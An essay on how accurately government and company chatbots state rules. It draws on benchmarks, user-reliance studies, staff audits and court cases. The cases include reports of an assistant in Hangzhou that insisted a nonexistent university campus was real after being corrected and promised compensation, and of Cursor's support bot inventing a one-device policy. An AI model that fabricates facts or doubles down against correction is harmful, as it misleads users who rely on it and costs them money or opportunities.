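Researchers could test the hypothesis on these data without writing new questions. For each question, they would find the answer that is correct in most states, then compare the error rate in those states with the error rate in the rest. If a model given the correct statute got 10 percent wrong in the majority states and 40 percent wrong in the others, that would be strong evidence of norm substitution. Differences in how clearly the statutes are written could explain some of the gap, but probably not one that large across many questions.

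LaborBench would allow a finer test. Many of its questions have several possible answers rather than just yes or no, so researchers could see whether the errors cluster on the most common rule. It covers 101 points of unemployment insurance in all 50 states and is based on tables that government lawyers update every year. *AI for Statutory Simplification* (Hariri and Ho, 2025) reports overall accuracy on LaborBench far below what promoters of such tools had promised, but low accuracy alone doesn't show whether the errors favor the most common rule.

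Models cite different laws when the place named is different. *Place Matters* (2025) gave three models the same legal scenarios set in different places, including Los Angeles and London. For family law, the models often cited the California Family Code for Los Angeles and several other laws for London. All three named the same law only about 40 percent of the time. These results cover only citations, and a model could cite the right code but still give the wrong rule.

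Models may also confuse one place's rule with another's, which is a different error from replacing a local rule with a general norm. *CrossLex* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can apply the laws of China, California and Germany to the same facts. In one example, a 16-year-old buys an online membership. The teenager may be able to cancel the contract in California, while in China the contract may depend on a guardian's approval. Models often chose the correct set of three conclusions but then failed to match each conclusion with its legal system.

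CrossLex probably understates how often models put general norms in place of local rules. It kept a question only if three other models agreed on the answer and cited the right law. If all three had stated the same general norm and cited the wrong law, the question would have been dropped. This check may have removed many of the cases that would best reveal the problem.

Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026), in *INCLUDE-2.0*, provide broader but more ambiguous evidence. They collected exam questions from 86 countries and separated those with the same answer everywhere, such as mathematics, from those whose answer varies by region, such as speed limits and voting ages. They asked each question in its original language and in English:

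| Model | Same answer everywhere: original | Same answer everywhere: English | Answer varies: original | Answer varies: English |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.1% | 75.5% | 77.7% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7% | 76.0% | 76.2% | 71.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77.0% | 76.0% | 75.9% | 67.7% |

Switching to English lowered scores more when the answer varied by region. Claude's score fell by about 8 points on those questions but only 1 point on the others. This may be because the original language is a clue to the country, and without it the model applies a rule common in the English-speaking world.

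However, English also lowered scores on obscure local facts, such as the names of traditional instruments, by 6 to 12 points. Those facts don't vary from country to country, so a general norm can't explain that drop. Translation may make local subjects harder to recognize.

### A test that would settle the question

None of these studies measures how often a model given an unusual institutional rule states the usual one instead, and no published experiment appears to have done so. The direct evidence is a few field cases, and the best of them, Alaska's, isn't about a rule. The experiments on memory and text suggest that a current model given a short, clear rule would rarely state the general norm instead. They provide much less evidence about long rulebooks, or about what models do when the rule is missing.

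A paired test could settle whether models put general norms in place of local rules. Researchers would survey real universities to find the norm on, say, 200 matters, such as the deadline for withdrawing. They would then write two versions of a rulebook for an invented university. The first would state the norm on every matter, and the second would change only the number or condition in each rule, giving a different but plausible rule. A model would answer the same 200 questions with each version and with no rulebook.

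These results are invented:

| Answer | Rulebook matches the norm | Rulebook departs from the norm | No rulebook |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| States the rule in the rulebook | 190 | 170 | – |
| States the norm instead | – | 22 | 130 |
| States the unusual rule instead | 1 | – | 2 |
| Other wrong answer | 5 | 5 | 28 |
| Declines to answer | 4 | 3 | 40 |

With these numbers, the norm-substitution rate would be 11 percent (22 of 200) when the model has the text and 65 percent when it doesn't. Both parts of the hypothesis would hold when the model has the text, because wrong answers rise from 6 to 27 when the rulebook departs from the norm, and 22 of those 27 state the norm. The model almost never makes the reverse mistake of stating the unusual rule when the rulebook gives the usual one, so chance is a poor explanation for these errors.

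If the 27 wrong answers were scattered over many rules, they would show only that the unusual rulebook was harder to apply. If the model made about 6 errors with either version, the hypothesis would be false for models that have the text, even if they constantly stated the norm when they didn't have it.

The design also rules out the other explanations for the errors. The researchers supply the rule directly, so a failed search can't be the cause. The university is invented, so there are no outdated rules to draw on. Neutral questions keep out the user's assumptions, and the researchers could then add leading ones, such as "I have until week 10 to withdraw, right?", to see how much the assumption affects the answers.

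They could also repeat the test with an ordinary search over the rulebook that departs from the norm. In the invented example, if the model then stated the norm 45 times instead of 22, the search would account for the 23 extra answers.

An ordinary accuracy test would easily miss an effect of this size. In the invented results, the model answers 95 percent of questions about usual rules correctly and 85 percent of questions about unusual ones. At a university where one rule in ten is unusual, its overall accuracy would be 94 percent, one point lower than at a university with no unusual rules.

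A university could run a small version of the test on its own chatbot. Staff would make a private copy of the regulations, change some ordinary deadlines to unusual ones, and check whether the answers change too.

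## Whether users check the answers, and how staff compare

A university can test its chatbot for errors using altered deadlines, but a student with a single answer has only the on-screen warning and the links below it. The argument that institutions can tolerate some errors depends partly on users reading the warnings and following the links, and also on how often staff would have got the same questions wrong.

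### How GOV.UK Chat warns its users

When the Government Digital Service first tested GOV.UK Chat with the public in 2023, some users underestimated or dismissed the risk of a wrong answer because they trusted the GOV.UK brand. *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024) describes three mistaken beliefs. Some users thought an answer could be wrong only if they had asked the question badly, some thought it couldn't be wrong because the information came from GOV.UK, and some thought they would spot any mistake. Users with this last belief may never open a link to check an answer, even if they accept that chatbots make mistakes.

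Early versions of the chatbot had a short warning on the start page, and later ones had a separate page to read before starting. Neither worked well enough, so the designers moved the warnings into the chat as a series of timed messages for new users. The messages explained that a chatbot can present false information confidently, and users had to choose "I understand" or "tell me more".

After these changes, just under 80 percent of research participants understood that the answers could be inaccurate. The team says this is much higher than in earlier tests, but it worded the question differently in those tests, so the size of the improvement is unclear. The figure also doesn't measure whether people check the chatbot's answers.

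By the 2026 release in the government's app, the team had cut the introduction to three messages: what the chatbot is for, a reminder to double-check answers, and how the government uses the conversations. The Government Digital Service reports that users appreciated being able to check answers at the source. It may well know how often they did this, because it analyzed 4,764 user journeys in its web pilot, but its summary of the findings doesn't include a figure.

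There is little good evidence on whether warnings change how much people rely on an answer. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) showed 52 people short passages of advice with a small disclaimer, a bold one, a banner at the top or no disclaimer. Participants rated the disclaimer's influence on them, on a scale from 1 to 5, at 3.40 when it was bold and 3.12 when there wasn't one. The differences were not statistically significant. Participants could not have been influenced by a disclaimer they didn't see, so the ratings are a poor measure of its effect. Some participants trusted the AI more because they took the warning as a sign that it was honest. Warnings could therefore backfire, but the study is too small to show how common that is.

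### How often people open the links

Google's search pages often begin with an AI-written summary that cites its sources. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) followed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. People clicked a cited source in about 1 percent of visits to pages with a summary. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8 percent of those visits, compared with 15 percent of visits to pages without one.

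Many of these searches probably had little at stake, and the researchers counted clicks on only the first three sources. They also collected the summaries in April, so some may have changed since people saw them. But even if people had opened sources ten times as often as recorded, they would have opened none in nine visits out of ten.

People don't check chatbots' answers much, even when asked to judge them. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) had 12 students evaluate the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. The students clicked ChatGPT's references most often, at a rate of about 12 percent. They were still mostly satisfied with the answers.

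In a larger experiment, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people eight difficult yes-or-no questions each, with answers from an invented AI called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Some came with an explanation, some with three links to real and relevant web pages, and some with both. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta:

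| What Theta's reply contained | When Theta was right | When Theta was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer only | 67% | 78% |
| Answer and links | 73% | 68% |
| Answer and explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Answer, explanation and links | 80% | 77% |

Links made people somewhat better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They lowered the share of wrong answers people accepted from about 80 percent to 73 percent, averaged over replies with and without an explanation. Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong, and most chatbots explain their answers by default.

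People opened a link in only about a quarter of the tasks that offered links, and 189 of the 308 people never opened any. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link got the question right only 37 percent of the time, even though the linked pages were generally accurate. Those who had links but didn't open them got it right 24 percent of the time.

The researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, and they paid everyone the same $3.75. A taxpayer with thousands of pounds at risk might check more often and more carefully. But a good official chatbot is right much more often than Theta was, so its users have less reason to doubt it.

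A link can also reassure people who don't open it. Some of Theta's users wrote that answers with sources seemed more credible. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), a large experiment, found that people who got references spent more time on their first task, but it found no evidence that they noticed invalid ones. The tribunal in the Air Canada case saw no reason why customers should double-check one part of a website against another, and these studies suggest that few would.

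### Why omissions are the hardest errors to catch

If a chatbot gives a false deadline, a user who opens the official page will see a different date and has a good chance of noticing the mistake. An omission is harder to notice because what the chatbot did say matches the page. In the parking example, the chatbot tells the resident that the city will refund the full months left on the permit, and the same statement appears under "Refunds" on the linked page. A resident who finds it will probably feel reassured and stop reading before the section on short-stay permits.

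Reading the whole page might not help, because the definition of a short-stay permit is on another page. If the city's chatbot linked only to the pages it used, as GOV.UK Chat does, and its search missed the definition, it would not link to that page. A resident could read everything the chatbot linked to and still believe the wrong answer. To catch the omission, they would have to suspect that something was missing and look for it themselves, which is much of the work the chatbot was supposed to save them.

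Kim and colleagues tested outright wrong answers, which a good source contradicts. People would probably catch fewer omissions, but no comparable experiment seems to have tested this.

An answer can also include the exception and still mislead people if it opens with a confident line. Three of Theta's explanations contradicted the wrong answers they were meant to support. For example, Theta answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share about half. When the explanation contradicted the wrong answer, 70 percent of people still gave that answer, compared with 83 percent when the explanation was consistent with it. The researchers didn't assign the contradictions at random, so differences between the questions may account for some of that gap.

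Readers can overlook a caveat even more easily than a contradiction. A reader who works out Brazil's share has to reject Theta's answer. But when GOV.UK Chat told a pensioner "no" about repaying the winter fuel payment and later advised checking a threshold, the pensioner could accept the "no" and treat the check as a formality.

The Government Digital Service is considering showing users the start of an answer while the chatbot is still writing the rest. This tested well, but it could make the first line more influential, since some users might act on it before the exception appeared. Putting the condition first would be safer. If the answer began "It depends on how long your permit lasts", the resident would know what to check without relying on a link.

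### How accurate staff are

A person who phones instead may also get a wrong answer. For the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025), auditors called the country's tax authority 167 times between February and May 2025 with general questions about taxes and benefits. They also listened to a representative sample of 153 recorded calls from the public. These are the results for general questions:

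| Subject | Auditors' calls: accurate | Auditors' calls: complete | Public's calls: accurate | Public's calls: complete |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Individual taxes | 17% | 17% | 50% | 38% |
| Benefits | 56% | 33% | 89% | 89% |
| Business taxes | 54% | 31% | 80% | 80% |

When the auditors asked about individual taxes, agents answered accurately only about one time in six. The auditors asked at most five questions, but the audit doesn't make clear whether that was per call or in total. If it was in total, one question that nearly every agent got wrong could have lowered the score a lot.

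The agents did better with the public than with the auditors, perhaps because the public asked easier questions. General calls include requests for another office's contact details, while the auditors asked only about tax. The figures for the public's calls are also rough, because only about a fifth of all calls are general, which would leave about ten recordings for each subject.

Most callers ask about their own accounts, for example to check on a benefit application. Agents answered these questions accurately 93 percent of the time for individual taxes, 98 percent for benefits and 71 percent for business taxes. A chatbot with no access to people's accounts can't answer these questions.

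The Canada Revenue Agency reports a higher figure in its notes for a parliamentary hearing, *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)* (2025): 94 percent accuracy, based on more than 130,000 reviews of calls. But when the auditors rechecked a sample of 51 reviews, they found that the agency's reviewers had overlooked missing information. The reviewers had rated every sampled call about business taxes accurate and complete, while the auditors found only half of them complete. If trained reviewers with a recording miss this many omissions, callers are unlikely to notice them.

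The auditors also asked the agency's chatbot, Charlie, six questions, two on each subject. Charlie answered two accurately, while other publicly available AI tools answered five accurately. Six questions are too few to rank Charlie against the agents. A chatbot with the agents' 54 percent accuracy on business taxes would get two or fewer right about 27 percent of the time. The result for the other tools is a little more informative, since a tool that was right half the time would get at least five right only 11 percent of the time.

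Charlie was then a rule-based chatbot, according to CFJC Today's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* (2025). The agency upgraded it to a generative version, similar to ChatGPT, that November. According to iPhone in Canada's *Auditor General Slams Ottawa’s $18 Million CRA Chatbot ‘Charlie’* (2025), the agency said the new version was about 90 percent accurate in tests before release, but that it couldn't confirm the real-world figure without reviewing every interaction. A random sample would be enough, because if the true accuracy is around 90 percent, checking 400 answers would usually give an estimate within three percentage points.

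*Taxpayer Assistance Centers Did Not Always Provide Accurate Guidance* (2026), an audit of the IRS by the US Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), found frequent errors in face-to-face service. TIGTA staff made 91 unannounced visits to IRS walk-in centers during the 2025 filing season and asked one of three tax questions each time. They received full assistance on 61 visits, and 28 of those answers (46 percent) were wrong. On another 19 visits, an employee such as a greeter gave a brief reply that was incomplete or inaccurate. In total, 47 of the 80 answers were wrong or incomplete. On the remaining 11 visits, the office was unexpectedly closed or a guard turned the visitor away.

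The sample wasn't random, so these rates may not hold for other visits. Twenty of the 28 wrong answers were to one question, about how someone can get their share of a joint refund when their spouse owes back taxes.

### Whether a person is still the better choice

Staff can ask about a person's circumstances before answering. The IRS requires employees at its walk-in centers to do this for tax questions, using a tool that leads them through the questions to ask. But TIGTA found that employees didn't always use the tool, even though the IRS had warned that they could be disciplined for not using it. In Canada, accuracy and completeness made up 9 percent of an agent's evaluation, while call times and keeping to a schedule made up 45 percent, so an agent who took longer to ask about a caller's situation could get a lower rating.

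Staff are also hard to reach. In 2024–25, callers to the Canadian agency waited an average of 31 minutes for an agent, whereas GOV.UK Chat replies in about 11 seconds. Agents answered only about a third of calls that year. Complaints about the agency rose 27 percent the following year, according to Niari (2026) in *Ombudsperson flags rising frustration with CRA services in new report*.

But long waits result partly from staffing decisions. The Auditor General of Canada reports that in 2022–23 the agency had about 7,800 agents and answered 70 percent of calls within 15 minutes. Two years later it had about 4,500 agents and answered 18 percent that quickly. A government that compares a chatbot with an understaffed helpline should also ask what a better helpline would cost.

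A chatbot's error can also affect more people than a staff member's. Suppose 1,000 people ask about a rule with an exception. If one agent in ten doesn't know the exception, about 100 callers get the wrong answer, and a caller who phones again will probably reach someone who knows it. If the search behind a chatbot always misses the exception, all 1,000 people get the wrong answer, and asking again doesn't help. However, the institution can correct the chatbot for everyone at once, while correcting a misunderstanding among thousands of agents takes much longer. If its chat records include contact details, it can also find the people the chatbot misled.

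Staff can also share a misunderstanding, since the same training and instructions can lead many employees to repeat an error, much as software does. If the American auditors asked their three questions about equally often, nearly every employee who gave full assistance got the one about the joint refund wrong.

An institution could have staff use a chatbot to help answer callers' questions. François Boileau, Canada's taxpayers' ombudsperson, suggested that AI could help agents understand an issue and answer consistently, according to The Canadian Press' *Watchdog says tax code is 'completely nuts' and calls for simplification, automation* (2026). The agent could ask about the caller's circumstances, and the chatbot could find the rule. This would work only if agents used the chatbot and noticed when it left something out, and the two audits suggest that neither is certain.

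Experts told CFJC Today that it was risky for the Canadian agency to turn to AI while its staff were struggling to give accurate answers. It makes sense to fix the staff's answers first, because if an agency's reviewers can't spot incomplete answers from its agents, they will probably miss them in a chatbot's answers too.

The best comparison would put the same questions to staff and to the chatbot, several times each, and score the answers for accuracy and completeness. TIGTA's *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026) found that the IRS had not even assessed the accuracy of the scripted chatbot or the staffed live chat in its collection service. The auditors identified 29 chatbot responses and 44 keywords or questions where the chatbot gave too little information or didn't recognize what the user had typed. The chatbot asks users two survey questions at the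 end of a session, but according to MeriTalk, IRS officials told the auditors that they don't collect or review users' answers.

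## Who pays when a company's chatbot misstates a rule

Users rarely check a chatbot's answer, so some will act on a wrong one and lose money. They can sue the company that runs the chatbot, but few such claims seem to have reached a judgment. The best known are a Canadian claim about an airline's refund rule, which succeeded, and a Chinese claim about an invented university campus, which failed.

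### Air Canada's bereavement fares

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the chatbot about bereavement fares, which are discounts for people traveling because of a death in their immediate family. The chatbot replied that customers who needed to travel immediately, or had already traveled, could apply for the discount with a refund form "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued".

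The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to another page of the website. According to that page, the airline did not accept requests after travel was complete. Moffatt relied on the chatbot and booked a one-way flight for the next day, then a return flight for November 18.

Moffatt also phoned the airline on November 11, and a representative said the discounted fare would be about $380 each way (all amounts are in Canadian dollars). The Civil Resolution Tribunal saw no evidence that the representative said anything about applying after the flight. If the subject didn't come up, the airline missed a chance to correct the chatbot's mistake.

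Moffatt applied for the discount on November 17, a day before the return flight, so even the rule on the linked page might have allowed a discount on that ticket, though the decision doesn't discuss this. The airline refused. In February 2023 a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed out that its reply had linked to the right page. The representative also said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot.

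Moffatt took the claim to the tribunal without a lawyer. The tribunal treated it as one of negligent misrepresentation, a civil wrong in which someone who owes a duty of care carelessly states something untrue, and another person reasonably relies on it and suffers a loss. Moffatt had to prove five things:

1. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care. It did, because it was selling a service to a consumer.
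2. The statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading. The airline's own page contradicted it.
3. Air Canada made the statement negligently. The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to ensure that its chatbot was accurate.
4. Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement. A customer had no way of knowing that one part of the website was accurate and another was not.
5. The reliance caused a loss. The tribunal accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full fare.

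Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, wrote that the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as "a separate legal entity", and called this "a remarkable submission". "Separate legal entity" is Rivers's description of what the argument amounted to, though lawyers' summaries, such as McMillan's *A Word of Caution*, often present it as the airline's own argument.

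The airline also relied on its Domestic Tariff, which contains its contract terms, but never gave the tribunal the relevant part. Rivers therefore held that it had not proved a contractual defense. A company that submitted its terms might have a stronger defense.

### An error in the award

The tribunal awarded $650.88 in damages. With $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees, Air Canada had to pay $812.02. But the decision also lists the price and taxes for each flight, and these add up to a different figure:

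| | Outbound | Return | Correct total | Total in the decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What Moffatt paid | $794.98 | $845.38 | $1,640.36 | $1,630.36 |
| Cost at the bereavement fare | $464.23 | $505.25 | $969.48 | $979.48 |
| Difference | $330.75 | $340.13 | $670.88 | $650.88 |

Rivers made two $10 arithmetic errors, both to Moffatt's disadvantage. One was in adding up the prices of the two tickets. The other was in the cost of the discounted outbound flight, which Rivers put at $474.23, although the fare of $380, charges of $62.12 and tax of $22.11 add up to $464.23. Rivers also changed Moffatt's estimate of the loss from $880.36 to $870.36, although Moffatt's figure matched the ticket prices.

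Rivers awarded damages to put Moffatt in the position they would have been in without the false statement, not to enforce the chatbot's answer as a binding promise. The amount is still about what it would have cost to honor the answer, because the discount was real and someone who knew the correct rule could have asked for it before flying.

### How far the decision reaches

The case is not evidence about language models. Moffatt used the chatbot about three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked. McMillan suggests the chatbot may have returned a scripted answer that was wrong or out of date. The Canadian technology lawyer Barry Sookman cites a report that the airline had not used AI to develop the chatbot. If the reply was scripted, many other customers may have received the same false statement.

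The legal principle is also older than chatbots. Sookman mentions a 1972 US appeals court decision that held an insurer to a policy renewal made by its computer, and quotes a Canadian judge's view that "Liability is not avoided by automating the actions in question."

*Moffatt* carries little weight as a precedent. The tribunal handles small claims quickly and informally, and it can consider evidence that a court would not admit. Rivers decided this claim on written submissions, and an employee represented the airline. Lenczner Slaght's *Whose Responsibility Is It Anyway?* (2024) equates the tribunal with Ontario's Small Claims Court. Moffatt could enforce the order through the Provincial Court, but other courts do not have to follow the tribunal's reasoning. The Canadian Bar Association's *National Magazine* said the rules on AI and corporate liability probably wouldn't come from a small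 claims court.

The decision is weakest on negligence. Sookman regrets that it includes so little about why Air Canada was careless. Rivers's main point was that customers shouldn't have to check one part of a website against another. That explains why it was reasonable for Moffatt to rely on the chatbot, but not what the airline should have done differently. Air Canada could have described how it tested the chatbot, or pointed to website terms that disclaimed liability, but apparently did neither. The decision therefore provides little guidance for cases where a company tests its chatbot thoroughly and warns its customers, but the chatbot still gives one of them a wrong answer.

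### The invented campus in Hangzhou

The Hangzhou Internet Court in China examined in much more detail what counts as reasonable care. In June 2025, a man surnamed Liang asked a general-purpose assistant about applying to a university, and it described a campus that did not exist. When Liang objected, the assistant said again that the campus was real and offered 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) in compensation if it was wrong. Liang then gave it admissions information from the university's website. *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), an article in the Chinese legal newspaper Zhejiang Fazhi Bao, reports that the assistant then said it had made a mistake and suggested that Liang sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court.

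Liang did so and asked for 9,999 yuan. The court dismissed the claim in December 2025, according to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), which reprints an analysis by the law firm King & Wood Mallesons. Some accounts, including one by Ivy Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG, date the ruling to January 2026. Neither side appealed.

The promise of 100,000 yuan did not bind the company. The court reasoned that an AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot make a promise or act as the company's agent. The company had not used the assistant to communicate an offer, and nothing showed that it had agreed to be bound by whatever the assistant generated. The court also held that users could not yet reasonably rely on a randomly generated promise like this one. A company that sets up its chatbot to quote prices or approve refunds might have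 a weaker defense, because it would be using the chatbot to communicate its decisions.

Liang sought compensation for the false information, claiming for a missed chance to apply and for the cost of checking the facts and pursuing the claim. The court held that the assistant was a service, not a product, so the company was liable only if it was at fault. It reasoned that nobody can set a workable quality standard for a tool with no specific purpose, and that inaccurate text is not usually highly dangerous. It also thought that the company had little ability to predict or control individual answers, and that strict liability could hold back the industry.

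The court then set out what a careful company must do. The duty is strict for content that the law prohibits. Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, explains in Zhejiang Fazhi Bao that a company is at fault as soon as its system generates such content. For accuracy, a company only has to make a reasonable effort, which means warning users prominently that answers may be wrong and using the technical measures common in the industry, such as RAG. The court found no fault because the company in this case used RAG and had put warnings on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat interface.

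This standard is easy to meet. Retrieval did not stop the assistant from inventing a campus or defending it after a correction, and there is little evidence that standing warnings change what users do. The court also called for a direct warning at the moment a user's major interests are at stake. Choosing a university seems to qualify, but the court accepted the general notices as enough. CTILS points out that assistants for healthcare or psychological counseling would have to meet a higher standard.

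The claim would have failed even if the company had been careless, because Liang offered no evidence of a missed application or extra costs, and the court found that the false information had not affected the decision about where to apply. The court had not published the full judgment as of February 2026, so accounts of its reasoning rely on what it has released.

### Why Moffatt won and Liang lost

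Liang would probably have lost under the Canadian test too, because it also requires reliance and a loss. Liang challenged the false statement during the same conversation and then disproved it using the university's website. Moffatt, by contrast, paid for two flights before learning the true rule, and the loss was easy to calculate from the tickets.

Who made the rule also matters a lot. Air Canada wrote its own refund policy, employed people who knew it, and could have compared the chatbot's answer with the page that answer linked to. The Chinese company had no connection with the university, and its chatbot answered questions on every subject. The Hangzhou court's point about limited control is a reasonable defense for that company, but a poor one for an airline whose chatbot misstates its own fares.

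Liang and Moffatt also had different relationships with the companies. Liang was a customer only in the sense that he had accepted a user agreement. Moffatt was buying a ticket from Air Canada, and the company's false statement was about what that ticket would cost. Air Canada made money from the error, because Moffatt would not have paid the full fare without it, while the Chinese company had nothing to gain from Liang's choice of university.

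The hardest case is probably a general-purpose assistant that misstates a company's rule. Suppose Moffatt had asked one about Air Canada's bereavement fares, received the same wrong answer and booked the same flights. He would have relied on the answer in the same way and lost the same amount. But Air Canada would not have made the statement, and the assistant's developer could point to its warnings and argue that it can't check every airline's rules. Moffatt would probably have had to bear the loss, which is another reason to worry if liability leads airlines to switch off their own chatbots.

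### The clinic's chatbot

A German court has since ruled against Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment company that argued it could not have foreseen its chatbot's error. The company is run by two doctors known as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. In April 2025, someone asked the chatbot on its website whether the two were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, and it replied that they were, although neither had completed any specialist training. When asked which specialist title they held, it named aesthetic medicine, which is not a recognized specialty in Germany.

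A consumer organization sued, and the Higher Regional Court of Hamm decided the case on May 12, 2026. The judgment, published by the consumer advice body Verbraucherzentrale NRW, includes the company's account that a contractor had trained the chatbot only on the clinic's own web pages and frequently asked questions, none of which described the two doctors as specialists. If this account is right, the chatbot generated false titles even though its sources were accurate.

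The company argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, so its answers were not the company's own acts. The court disagreed, largely because the company had fixed the problem so easily. After the complaint, the company had instructed the chatbot to answer neutrally when a question contained the German word for a specialist, and had added a filter that removed the word from replies. The court took this as proof that the company controlled the chatbot and could have prevented the error before launch, since patients were bound to ask about the doctors' qualifications.

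An airline can expect questions about refunds, and a shop can expect questions about returns, so a court might require them to test their chatbots' answers to those questions before launch. It would be harder to show that a company should have foreseen a question about an obscure exception.

The company also argued that people know AI makes mistakes and would check the doctors' profiles on the website. The court replied that many people trust a computer's answer more than a human's because they think machines make fewer mistakes. It added that the company would hardly have installed a chatbot it expected customers to distrust.

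Eckert (2026), in *Liability for AI*, concludes that even a company that trains its chatbot only on accurate data is responsible for its false answers. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) goes further and describes the Hamm and Moffatt decisions as possible signs of a trend toward strict liability in practice. That overstates Moffatt, because the airline offered no evidence that it had taken care. And the Hamm case was not about compensation, so a patient seeking damages would have to bring a separate claim. The consumer organization won €260 in costs and an order against repeating the claims, backed by fines of up to €250,000. The court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice and did not decide whether a company is responsible for errors that a user provokes with leading questions.

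In another German case, a Munich court held Google liable for false statements in its AI-written search summaries. Google argued that users could check the linked sources and knew not to trust AI blindly, according to The Star's *Court finds Google liable for false AI answers in landmark case* (2026). The court rejected this because readers could understand the summary on its own and saw no sign that it was unreliable. The harm in this case was to someone's reputation, so the ruling is less at odds with the Hangzhou one than it looks. A warning can help the person who reads a summary much more than the person it describes.

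Customers who blame a chatbot for a financial loss don't always recover it. In a case decided by Kifid (2026), the Dutch complaints body for financial services, a customer of the bank bunq had been unable to use her savings for more than two months. She blamed wrong and incomplete advice from the bank's chatbots, among other things. Kifid upheld part of her complaint but rejected her claim for money. Her complaint also covered a late reply to a request for personal data, so its partial success doesn't necessarily mean the chatbots were at fault.

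### Cursor's invented policy

A chatbot can also invent a rule for its own company. In April 2025, a support chatbot called Sam told a customer of the AI coding company Cursor that a new policy limited each subscription to one device. The claim spread on Reddit and Hacker News before Cursor co-founder Michael Truell corrected it, according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies*. "We have no such policy," Truell wrote, and blamed "an incorrect response from a front-line AI support bot".

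The incident apparently didn't lead to a court case, and it is hard to see who would have had a large claim. A developer who bought a second subscription because of Sam's answer could ask for a refund. Someone who decided not to subscribe after reading about the policy would have lost very little, although the company would have lost a customer. False restrictions like this one may be less likely to produce lawsuits than false promises, because people who believe them often go without what they wanted.

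Cursor's customers were unusually well placed to catch the error because many use the product every day on more than one computer and discuss it in public. A bereaved passenger who asks once about a refund rule has nobody to compare answers with.

Companies can also insure themselves against such errors. PYMNTS reports that in May 2025 Lloyd's of London launched policies, offered through the startup Armilla, that cover court claims from people harmed by a faulty AI product. Insurance spreads the cost of errors among the companies that buy it, but it doesn't help a customer who never finds out the answer was wrong.

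### New legislation

A 2025 California law, AB 316, stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. According to DLA Piper, they can still dispute whether the harm was foreseeable or whether the AI caused it at all. As of June 2026, DLA Piper knew of no US decision similar to Moffatt.

New York has considered a much broader measure. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), a bill from Senator Kristen Gonzalez, covers chatbots that stand in for an organization's staff. The organization could not disclaim liability for materially misleading or incorrect answers that cause financial loss, and telling customers that they are talking to a chatbot would not be enough to avoid it. The organization would also have to make sure the answers match its formal policies. The bill would apply to government bodies, but not to developers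 that merely license their technology to the organization.

An organization would avoid liability if it corrected the information and substantially repaired the harm within 30 days of learning about it. This provision is sensible because it gives companies a reason to settle small complaints quickly. In Moffatt's case, the airline says it offered a $200 coupon, which would hardly have repaired a loss of more than $650.

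The bill would prohibit organizations from disclaiming liability, but it doesn't clearly state that every harmful error creates liability, so a court might still require the customer to prove negligence. It would do little for someone who asks a general-purpose assistant about another company's rules, because the duty to match formal policies seems to cover only the organization's own.

The bill has made little progress. It was close to a Senate vote in March 2025 but went to the Rules Committee that June, according to Plural's *S 5668* (2025). PRIA's *Relates to liability for misleading, incorrect, contradictory or harmful information* lists its last action as a return to an earlier committee on January 7, 2026. Some of the bill's provisions on companion chatbots became law through the state budget in 2025. In August 2026, Gonzalez introduced a narrower bill, the New York State Senate's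 *Senate Bill S10675* (2026), which covers chatbots that impersonate licensed professionals and would not help a customer who loses a refund.

Even a bill requiring generative AI systems to warn users that their output may be inaccurate failed in New York, where Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it in November 2026. Campbell (2026), in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*, reports that Hochul found the bill too broad because it would also have applied to artistic content and might have violated free-speech protections. That objection is weaker against the liability bill, which applies when a wrong answer causes harm.

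The European Union's revised rules on defective products also won't help a customer who misses a refund because of a chatbot's wrong answer, because they don't cover purely financial losses. The rules apply to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026, and they treat software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, but can claim compensation only for death, injury, damaged property, and lost or corrupted data. A customer who loses only money would have to rely on national law instead, such as the law of contract or negligence.

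## Who pays when a government's chatbot misstates a rule

Air Canada could have given Jake Moffatt a refund without breaking any law, because it had written the refund rule and would have been spending its own money. A government agency usually administers taxes or benefits set by the legislature, and an official who describes them wrongly doesn't change them. If an official chatbot tells someone that a gift is tax-free when it isn't, the tax is still due, and the agency may have no power to waive it.

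### When HMRC has to honor its own mistake

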